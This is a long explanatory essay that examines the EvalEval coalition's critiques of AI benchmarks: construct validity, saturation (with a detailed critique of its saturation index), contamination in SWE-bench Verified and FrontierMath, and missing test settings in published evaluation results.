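# EvalEval's critique of AI evaluation and its place in the debate over evaluation science

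## What is EvalEval, and why does it doubt that benchmarks measure what they claim?

EvalEval, short for "Evaluating Evaluations", is a research coalition that studies how people test AI systems and report the results. Three organizations host it: Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public repository of AI models and datasets; the University of Edinburgh; and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models and testing software. EvalEval has three working groups, which handle research, infrastructure and organization. On the website of a later project, it describes itself as a community of more than 500 people, but its study of benchmark saturation has 37 authors, and its paper about Evaluation Cards, a tool for reading published results, has 48.

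An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of how an AI model or system behaves. Most of the dispute concerns *benchmarks*, evaluations that compare models using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. A developer usually runs several benchmarks on a new model and publishes the scores in a *model card* or *system card*, the document that describes the model. Evaluation by the developer is called *first-party*, and evaluation by anyone else is called *third-party*.

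EvalEval makes four complaints about this practice. Many benchmarks have weak *construct validity*, meaning that they do not adequately measure the property their makers name, such as reasoning or safety. Many reach *saturation*, where the best models score near the observed ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. Developers and others publish scores without the prompts, settings and other details needed to interpret them. Few of them carry out *social impact evaluation*, which tests for effects such as bias, privacy loss, environmental cost and labor conditions. The complaint about validity comes first logically, because precision and documentation add little to a score that does not measure the intended property.

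The coalition first focused on social harm. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face led its founding document, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), which she wrote with Zeerak Talat, who shares equal credit, and other colleagues. Thirty experts from industry, academia, civil society and government met in two workshops, one to sort the possible impacts and one to consider which ones could be tested. Thirty more researchers joined at a conference session that year. The framework sorts the impacts of a base model into seven categories, and a revised version is a chapter in an Oxford handbook.

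On 15 December 2024, twelve organizers, including Solaiman and Talat, held a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They wrote on the event's page, NeurIPS's *Evaluating Evaluations*, that researchers have no standard for assessing the wider effects of generative AI. In the last session, they invited attendees to join working groups on research outputs and infrastructure, according to Ghosh, Talat and colleagues' slides, *Evaluating Evaluations*.

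Two more workshops followed, both in San Diego. EvalEval ran the first on 8 December 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, and the University of California San Diego. It had 121 attendees, according to the page for EvalEval's *Evaluating AI in Practice*, and its program covered statistical methods, social effects and the interpretation of results. The second was on 4 July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. According to MCML's *ACL 2026 Workshop on Evaluating Evaluations*, its topics included measurement theory, and its program included a shared task on building a standardized database of evaluation results.

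EvalEval's measurement theory came largely from outside the group. One of the nine talks that EvalEval's *Accepted Papers* lists for the 2024 workshop was *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), by Wallach, Desai and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research. Much of the argument comes from two other papers. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, mainly at MIT and Stanford, examines what evidence a claim about an AI system needs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, with lead authors at Oxford, reviews 445 benchmarks.

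The groups overlap. Su Lin Blodgett worked on both the 2023 framework and the Microsoft paper. Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo, from the MIT and Stanford team, and Jan Batzner, from the Oxford team, also co-wrote the coalition's saturation study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). But only the saturation study lists EvalEval as the project's home on its first page; the validity papers credit other institutions and funders. The coalition's own large studies mostly measure saturation and reporting, so its case on validity depends heavily on work it hosted or that its members helped write elsewhere.

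### From a concept to a claim

Construct validity comes from psychology, where testers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Psychologists call such an abstract property a *construct*. To measure a construct, a benchmark's maker has to define it in terms of something observable, choose tasks to represent it, and score the answers. Then somebody, often a different person, makes a claim based on the score.

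*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), the full-length version of the workshop paper, builds on a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The scheme distinguishes the loose "background concept", the explicit "systematized concept", the measurement instruments and the resulting measurements. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, which give only a high-level definition of a stereotype and leave crowdworkers to fill in the rest. As a result, one worker may count a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype and another may not. Writing out the full definition would also let people who cannot read the code, such as members of the groups concerned,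 object before anyone builds the test.

An example from Salaudeen and colleagues shows what each step requires. Suppose a system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and its developer concludes that the system can reason in general.

Education researchers mean several things by mathematical reasoning, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about reasoning in general. Wallach and colleagues point out that benchmark makers differ too. The makers of the MATH benchmark speak of problem-solving, while those of FrontierMath speak of possible contributions to mathematical research. So the developer needs a definition, such as "finding a valid chain of steps to the solution of an unfamiliar problem". People who study reasoning should be able to confirm that the definition covers the main parts of the concept and excludes what does not belong, such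 as quick arithmetic.

Next, the tasks have to represent that definition. Olympiad problems cover a limited set of topics in a particular style. Mapping the topics would show what is missing, and searching the training data would show whether the problems were new to the system. Bean and colleagues use AIME as an example of a skew that can be hard to see. The exam doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a score on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

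The score needs a scoring rule that fits the definition, and a margin of error. A rule that checks only final answers gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty steps. With only twenty problems, a score of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89%, even if we treat the problems as a random sample from a larger pool.

The further evidence a developer needs depends on the claim. A claim that the system will also do well on problems from a linear algebra textbook is easy to support, because textbook accuracy is a *criterion*, something one can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a *construct*, which one can't measure directly, so Salaudeen and colleagues ask for three kinds of evidence. The parts of the test should relate to one another as the parts of the skill do (structural validity). Scores should rise and fall with other measures of the same skill, such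 as expert assessments (convergent validity). Scores should not track unrelated things, such as memorization or verbal fluency (discriminant validity). Some mathematics tests have had trouble with discriminant validity. Wallach and colleagues cite work in which results tracked how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.

General reasoning is broader still. It includes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and olympiad problems reveal little about these. The developer would need to test those abilities too, and would need a theory of how they relate to mathematical skill and to each other. Psychologists call such a theory a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI evaluation still lacks one. The developer's conclusion may still be true, and other evidence may show it, but twenty olympiad answers alone cannot.

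### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those articles, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

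| What the article does | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others on similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

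Of the definitions that the reviewers found, 47.8% were of contested phenomena, such as harmlessness, where a definition settles little because people disagree about it. That is about 37% of all the benchmarks, though Bean and colleagues at one point give 47.8% as the share of the whole set. Convenience also shaped the tasks, with 12.3% of the benchmarks using only readily available datasets and another 27.0% using them in part.

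These counts cover only what authors wrote, and an article can omit a defense of a sound benchmark or include one for a poor benchmark. In a sample of 46 articles that two people read, the reviewers' agreement beyond chance was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A search of conference proceedings can also miss tests that companies release on their own. The review is therefore good evidence that benchmark makers often fail to show validity, but weaker evidence of how many benchmarks lack it.

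Its eight recommendations follow the same steps from concept to claim. Benchmark makers should define the phenomenon and measure its parts separately. They should keep other skills out of the score, for example by testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format. They should sample from the whole range of relevant tasks and state the limits of any dataset they reuse. To prepare for *contamination*, the leak of test items into training data, they should hold some items back. They should also report uncertainty, analyze models' errors, and argue openly for the benchmark's validity.

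The team applied this checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and judged it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time and the benchmark's creators did no error analysis. They are more doubtful about treating a GSM8K score as evidence of logical reasoning.

### SWE-bench Verified

A carefully made benchmark is not necessarily valid. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a report or request and the old code, writes a change, and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI thought many of the tasks were unfair. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and in August 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became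 standard in model announcements.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had not asked for. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

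OpenAI audited only a set of hard problems it had picked out, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still more than the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's page for *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

Bad tests of this kind lower scores, while contamination raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, it drew on the release notes of Django, a web framework, for a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For certain tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement. This shows that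 the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but not how much the exposure raised their scores.

The benchmark was supposed to measure skill at software engineering, but its scores also partly reflected whether models could guess the names its strict tests required and, because of contamination, what they had memorized. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but the scores alone didn't show how much of the gain came from better engineering. Even with sound tests, the benchmark would have covered only part of software engineering, because its tasks are mostly simple bug fixes in familiar repositories, as Brand and Denain of Epoch AI observe.

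OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some of the faults inflate models' scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI did both audits without EvalEval's involvement. That makes them stronger support for the coalition's complaint, because they found faults in a benchmark OpenAI had curated and another it had endorsed.

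### Can a flawed benchmark still be useful?

OpenAI also says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release. The benchmark already had many of its faults then. The natural defense of such imperfect benchmarks is that they roughly work, everyone uses them, and better models tend to score higher.

Wallach and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that rough tests no longer suffice now that companies deploy AI in so many real settings. They cite a series of critics who agree. Their reply is weak because they give no case in which a flawed score led someone to a bad decision.

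Salaudeen and colleagues concede more, which makes their position stronger. They grant that when a new training method raises scores on several benchmarks, it tends to help on new tasks as well. They also agree with Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, two specialists in educational testing, that a test can be valid for a given use even if nobody can say what construct it measures. If accuracy on olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on problems from a linear algebra textbook, one can use it to make that prediction. On this view, an imperfect benchmark still supports claims, only narrower ones. But somebody has to check that the scores do predict useful performance. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never the test itself.

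Their main case is GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They think GPQA gives fairly good evidence that a model can answer questions like these, though they would like a check on which topics the questions leave out. They say the broader claim that a model can answer scientific questions in general still needs a test of whether GPQA scores predict later performance on specialized assessments. They also cannot tell whether GPQA shows that a model can reason, because the questions might measure stored knowledge instead. They looked only at evidence in the original GPQA paper, so later studies may have filled some of these gaps.

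The defense therefore works for benchmarks that someone has checked against the outcome of interest. Such checks seem to be uncommon, since fewer than a third of the articles in the Oxford review compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. A check can also go out of date; the link between SWE-bench Verified and coding skill weakened once models had seen the answers. And checking a benchmark for one use does not validate it for another. A test that ranks coding models correctly may be no guide to how dangerous they are. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act nevertheless refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

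## How does EvalEval define benchmark saturation, and does its study hold up?

A benchmark can measure the right skill and still not show which of two strong models is better at it. EvalEval's main evidence on this problem is a saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues, which appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They call a benchmark saturated when its top scores are indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the top scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they call this *stagnation*, because better models may still score clearly higher. In their conference slides, they give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation.

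The definition does not depend on human performance. Reliable human baselines are often missing, and a benchmark may still distinguish between models after they have all surpassed humans.

### How the index works

The *saturation index* runs from 0 to 1 and compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the measurement error in that gap. Call their scores s₁ and s₅, and the number of questions n. The calculation has four steps:

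1. Effective test size: m = n^α, where α is 0.5 by default.
2. Standard error of the gap: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m].
3. Gap in units of error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
4. Index: exp(−R²).

When R is small, luck could easily account for the gap, and the index is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high.

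Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. With α at 0.5, the effective size is √1,000, or about 32 questions. The standard error is about 6.2 points, about twice the 3-point gap, so R is about 0.48 and the index is about 0.79, which is high.

With the same models and test but α set to 1, all 1,000 questions count, as in the textbook formula. The standard error falls to 1.1 points, R rises to about 2.7, and the index drops to about 0.0006, which is very low.

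Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full n would let the largest ones dominate. That is a reasonable motive when comparing benchmarks, but the index's "measurement error" is then not the sampling error of any actual test. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, it is more than five times the sampling error.

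In the conference version's sensitivity check, three changes to the method each leave the ranking of benchmarks much the same but move more than half of them to a different bin. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 gives a correlation of 0.92 with the original ranking, and 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same bin. Lowering α to 0, which treats every benchmark as if it had one question, gives a correlation of 0.88 and keeps 23.3% in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five gives a correlation of 0.92 and keeps 48.3% in the same bin.

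Akhtar and colleagues reply that most changes are between neighboring bins. This is not true of the five worked examples in their appendix, at least when α is changed to 1. The last column below applies their formula with α = 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap in points | R | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
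| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 (high) | 0.0002 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.0001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.0001 (very low) |

All five change bins, and three of them move by two bins or more.

The textbook setting isn't clearly right either. The top five models on MATH-500 all score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and it would be odd to call that low saturation. Part of the problem is that the index compares the best of the five models with the worst. If five models had the same ability and independent errors, chance alone would typically put the first and last about 1.6 standard errors apart. With α at 1, that gives an index of about 0.07, so such models would usually be rated "low" in saturation.

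The bins also fit poorly with the paper's significance test. Akhtar and colleagues treat two models as statistically similar at the 95% level when R is below 1.96, which corresponds to any index above about 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, has an R of 1.23 at the default setting, so its top models count as statistically similar. Akhtar and colleagues still write that the benchmark "retains strong discriminative power". The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding how many are saturated.

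### Which benchmarks saturate?

To choose their sample, Akhtar and colleagues read 61 model reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports used 190 benchmarks, and a search of highly cited papers added two. The team kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and adequate leaderboard data. Benchmarks from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of those reports. The team then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones, and ended with 60. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, output format, languages, known flaws and who wrote the questions, and a second person reviewed each entry.

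On the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks score 0.7 or more, and 14 of those score 0.9 or more. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated comes from this count. The sample consists mostly of well-known tests that developers like to report, so the share may differ among less popular ones.

The February preprint's abstract speaks of five hypotheses about why benchmarks saturate, and the conference version lists six.

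| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, compared with private ones | 52 and 8 (56 and 4 in another version) | No meaningful difference |
| English-only, compared with multilingual | 44 and 16 | More saturation in English, but those tests are older |
| Synthetic or partly automated, compared with human-written | 5 synthetic, 13 mixed, 24 by experts, 18 by crowdworkers | Experts' tests do better than crowdworkers'; the synthetic ones score low but are recent |
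| Closed-ended answers, compared with open-ended | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used | All 60 | A modest rise with age; no significant link to citations after controlling for age |
| Built from templates, compared with varied wording | 14 and 46 | No significant difference |

Akhtar and colleagues say that keeping test questions private does not protect benchmarks from saturation, but their sample is too small to show this. The number of private benchmarks is 8 in one version of the paper and 4 in another. In a group of four, whether one benchmark is saturated changes the group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. At most, the finding rules out a very large benefit from keeping questions private.

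Benchmark makers also have a different reason to hide questions, which is to stop models from training on them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, a mainly Stanford group, two of whom also co-wrote the saturation study, describe private benchmarks this way, though they say the secrecy somewhat reduces trust. A private test may prevent such training even if the top five models' scores are close together, so the saturation result gives benchmark makers no reason to publish their questions.

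The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five. The trend is not statistically significant, and the difference amounts to two or three benchmarks in the oldest group. Akhtar and colleagues admit this but still report the rise with age in their abstract. They are stricter with the other hypotheses, and reject the one about private tests because they found no significant difference.

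Their second argument for age is a regression that estimates the effect of each property while holding the others fixed. Age and test size have the most consistent effects. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in the index, but it uses at least nine kinds of predictor on only 60 benchmarks, which makes a close fit easy to get. That fit may not carry over to new benchmarks.

Larger tests have lower indices, partly because the number of questions, n, is in the formula. In the worked example above, a test with 16,000 questions and the same two scores would have an index of 0.39 instead of 0.79. Larger tests do measure more precisely, but that is clear without a survey of 60 benchmarks, so the correlation adds little.

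**Languages and format.** The multilingual tests are 32.9 months old on average and the English-only ones 48.9, so Akhtar and colleagues reasonably don't credit multilinguality for any difference in saturation. The comparison of open-ended and closed-ended answers is the cleanest of the six because the two groups are similar in size and age. It is fair evidence that replacing multiple choice with open-ended answers does little by itself to keep a benchmark useful.

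Heavily cited benchmarks appear more saturated, but after controlling for benchmark age, the correlation between citations and saturation is 0.22 and not significant (p = 0.12). The number of developers' reports that use a benchmark is almost unrelated to its saturation index. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that long exposure matters more than popularity, though they add that they cannot determine the cause from their data.

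Expert curation is the only design choice that the conference abstract credits with making benchmarks more durable. The groups differ significantly in age, and crowdworkers' tests are the oldest, but Akhtar and colleagues report that experts' tests are less saturated at comparable ages. They name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as two that have lasted. But their list of expert-made tests also includes MATH-500, which has a saturation index of 0.92. The advantage may be real, but the evidence for it is thin.

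All these results depend on public leaderboards, which often leave out new models or mix results from different test settings. Akhtar and colleagues disclose that some coalition members, including co-authors, worked on models or evaluations in the study. They applied the same procedure to every benchmark.

### Saturated, stuck or solved

The index measures only the first of the definition's two conditions, how close the top scores are to each other. For the second, Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score in place of the ceiling. The best model always meets that standard because its own score sets the ceiling. The count of 29 therefore includes any benchmark whose top models have similar scores, whether those scores are high or low.

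LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has the highest index of the five worked examples, yet the top models score only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say this looks like stagnation.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides a more extreme case. It tested five AI models on 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. These results give a saturation index of about 0.78, so the test would count as highly saturated even though the models failed almost every problem.

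Real saturation can be good news. If the best models all score near the true ceiling of a valid benchmark, they have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues say. According to their slides, the worst case is saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems, because people may then believe that a question about AI's abilities has been settled. SWE-bench Verified came close to this, since leaked answers and faulty tests had distorted its scores. The index can only show which benchmarks to examine, and someone has to read the questions and the models' answers to tell good saturation from bad.

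### FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-2

Both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI are among the 60 benchmarks, and their hardest recent versions show how quickly an expert-made test can become saturated. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. Most of the problem writers were mathematics professors and postdocs, who spent weeks on research and then condensed it into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI had warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

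Later that year GPT-5 Pro reached 13%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were among those held back, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped. The arrangement shows that a benchmark can be closed to the public but open to one developer, a case that a simple split between public and private doesn't cover.

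An AI-assisted review in May 2026 also flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the final share of problems with errors as 42%. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. A perfect mathematician might have scored as little as 62% on the original Tier 4, so the corrections probably account for part of the later rise in scores.

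On the corrected set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. In September 2026 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch. OpenAI uses the same word in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

EvalEval's index, by contrast, is only moderate for those three models alone, at about 0.43 with α at 0.5. Epoch AI meant that the test had almost no room left for higher scores. The index measures whether the leading models' scores are close together, and they were not yet. Tier 4 could still show that Fable 5 was behind Astra, but it could hardly show that a later model was ahead.

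This seems to be mostly the good kind of saturation. Mathematicians had checked the problems. In 量子位's article, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

The climb on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the puzzles mentioned above, took about 18 months. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This makes ARC-AGI a much weaker example of a lasting expert-made test, and it was one of only two in the saturation study. Both climbs took less than two years, so they fall entirely within the study's youngest age group.

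### The four recommendations

Akhtar and colleagues first advise benchmark makers to *increase resolution*, so that real differences between models exceed the measurement error. Makers can add questions, choose harder ones, report results by subskill or use several measures. This advice is sound on statistical grounds and doesn't depend on the index. But extra questions help little if the best models already answer nearly all questions of that type correctly.

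They also recommend *regular updates*, such as rotating hidden questions or collecting new ones that current models get wrong, but the evidence for this is weaker. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new material over time, yet score 0.99 and 0.77. The paper cites Dynabench, BIG-Bench and Stanford's HELM as examples of designs that hold up, but none of them is among the 60 benchmarks, and the team had excluded BIG-Bench for lack of adequate leaderboard data. Updates may still be worthwhile because they limit contamination.

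Leaderboards should report confidence intervals and the spread among the top models beside the best score. This would take little effort and would stop developers from presenting a half-point lead as progress. Readers could also judge for themselves how close the top models are, without accepting a particular α.

Finally, makers should *set rules for revision and retirement* when they design a benchmark, and apply them once the best models become indistinguishable. The index is a poor trigger by itself because its bins depend so much on the settings. The rules should rest on an ordinary significance test and on how much room for improvement is left. This advice matters most for regulators. Akhtar and colleagues warn in their slides that governments often cannot update a fixed list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. Tier 4, for example, went from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months.

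## What does EvalEval find missing from published evaluation results?

To interpret a score, a reader has to know how the testers produced it. Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The testers used different *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tasks and scores the answers. EvalEval has studied missing test details like these and, separately, missing reports on social harms.

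### Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) uses the LLaMA example to argue for a shared format for results. The project consists of that format and a public database. Each record covers one test run and identifies the tester, the source of the result and the model. It also has fields for settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are, and for the exact meaning of the score. For instance, Llama-2-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 5.47 or 8.79 on the same text, depending on whether the software averages over word fragments or whole words.

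Converters translate the output of three common harnesses, including Stanford's HELM and UK AISI's Inspect, and volunteers add results from leaderboards and papers. By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors may leave out settings they do not know, because a stricter rule would exclude many existing results.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a website that displays these records together with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. If someone says that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a reader can trace the figure to one outside company's run of MATH-500. The site computes four signals:

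| Signal | What it tells the reader | How the site computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings for a rerun are available | Flags results that lack temperature or maximum answer length; for agents, which act over many steps, also the harness, plan or limits |
| Completeness | How much documentation the benchmark has | Share of 28 fields with an entry, such as goals, scoring rules and limitations |
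| Provenance | Who reported the score | Labels the reporter as the developer, an outsider or both together, and lists risks linked to the benchmark |
| Comparability | Whether reported scores agree | Flags gaps of more than 5% of the scoring range between setups or reporters |

The site gives no grades, but Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may still present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, even though it shows only that the documentation exists.

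### The audit

In June 2026 the site covered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the evaluation. The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

The paper gives two rates of disagreement for the remaining pairs. Of the about 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, 7.2% (about 65) had at least one metric that differed by more than 5% of its range. Disagreement was also found in 51.9% (94 of 181) of *metric groups*, in which several organizations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric.

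The paper calls the two rates equivalent, but they have different denominators. Since there were only 181 groups, some 700 or more of the 900 pairs had no shared metric and could not count as disagreements. The 51.9% rate is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores conflict, though 181 groups is a small and probably unrepresentative set.

Some of the conflicts may be errors by the site's software, which matches different names for the same model, benchmark or metric. In a check of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. Merging two different tests creates a false conflict, and splitting one test in two can make each half appear to have a single reporter. In one of the paper's examples of conflict, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while the testing group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%.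 Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the example does not include the size either group tested.

The database also misses some results, so 98.2% is probably too high an estimate for all published work. For example, GPT-5's page lists the FrontierMath benchmark as having scores only from the developer, although Epoch AI also tests models on it.

The documentation figure is the weakest evidence of the three. A completeness of 10.7% means 3 of the 28 fields have an entry. Many of the other fields depend on Auto-BenchmarkCards, a tool that uses a language model to write benchmark descriptions from papers and code repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have such a description. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description score 93% and the rest score 11%. The median benchmark therefore scores low mainly because the database has no matching description of it,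 regardless of what its makers published.

### Missing from the database or from the source?

The 96.5% figure has a similar problem. The EvalEval Coalition's site treats "every absent field as a claim not made", but the source can include a setting that the database lacks. HELM's run files, for example, contain temperature and maximum answer length, and Batzner and colleagues built a converter that reads them. Yet Reuel and colleagues print a HELM record for GPT-4o that shows neither setting, because the scores came from a summary file. The site would flag that result even if HELM had published everything needed.

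The same could happen with papers, because a contributor who copies a table of scores may miss settings given in an appendix. In May, 71% of the runs in Every Eval Ever came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Evaluation Cards covers fewer results, so alphaXiv's share there may differ. But a few large sources seem to lower the overall reporting rate. When Batzner and colleagues give each of the database's 31 formats equal weight, 23% of rows include a temperature, compared with about 6% of the combinations in the audit.

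Reuel and colleagues also conclude that developers disclose less than outsiders. For 180 pairs with results from both, the developers' rows contained 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% in the outsiders' rows. None of the converters that Batzner and colleagues describe takes system cards as input, so the 0.0% may reflect how the data was collected more than what developers disclose.

The audit shows that someone relying on the database could not rerun most of its results, but it doesn't show how often the original publications contain the missing settings. Neither paper reports checking a random sample of flagged results against those publications, which would be a good way to find out.

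### ARC-AGI-3

Test settings can change a result a great deal, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a model has to work out by acting. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

The earlier GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% on the adapted one, at $19,000. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted one preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains.

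OpenAI had already made this argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two kinds of memory. Sol had scored 7.8% on the official setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol beat Anthropic's Opus 5 with the new settings. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

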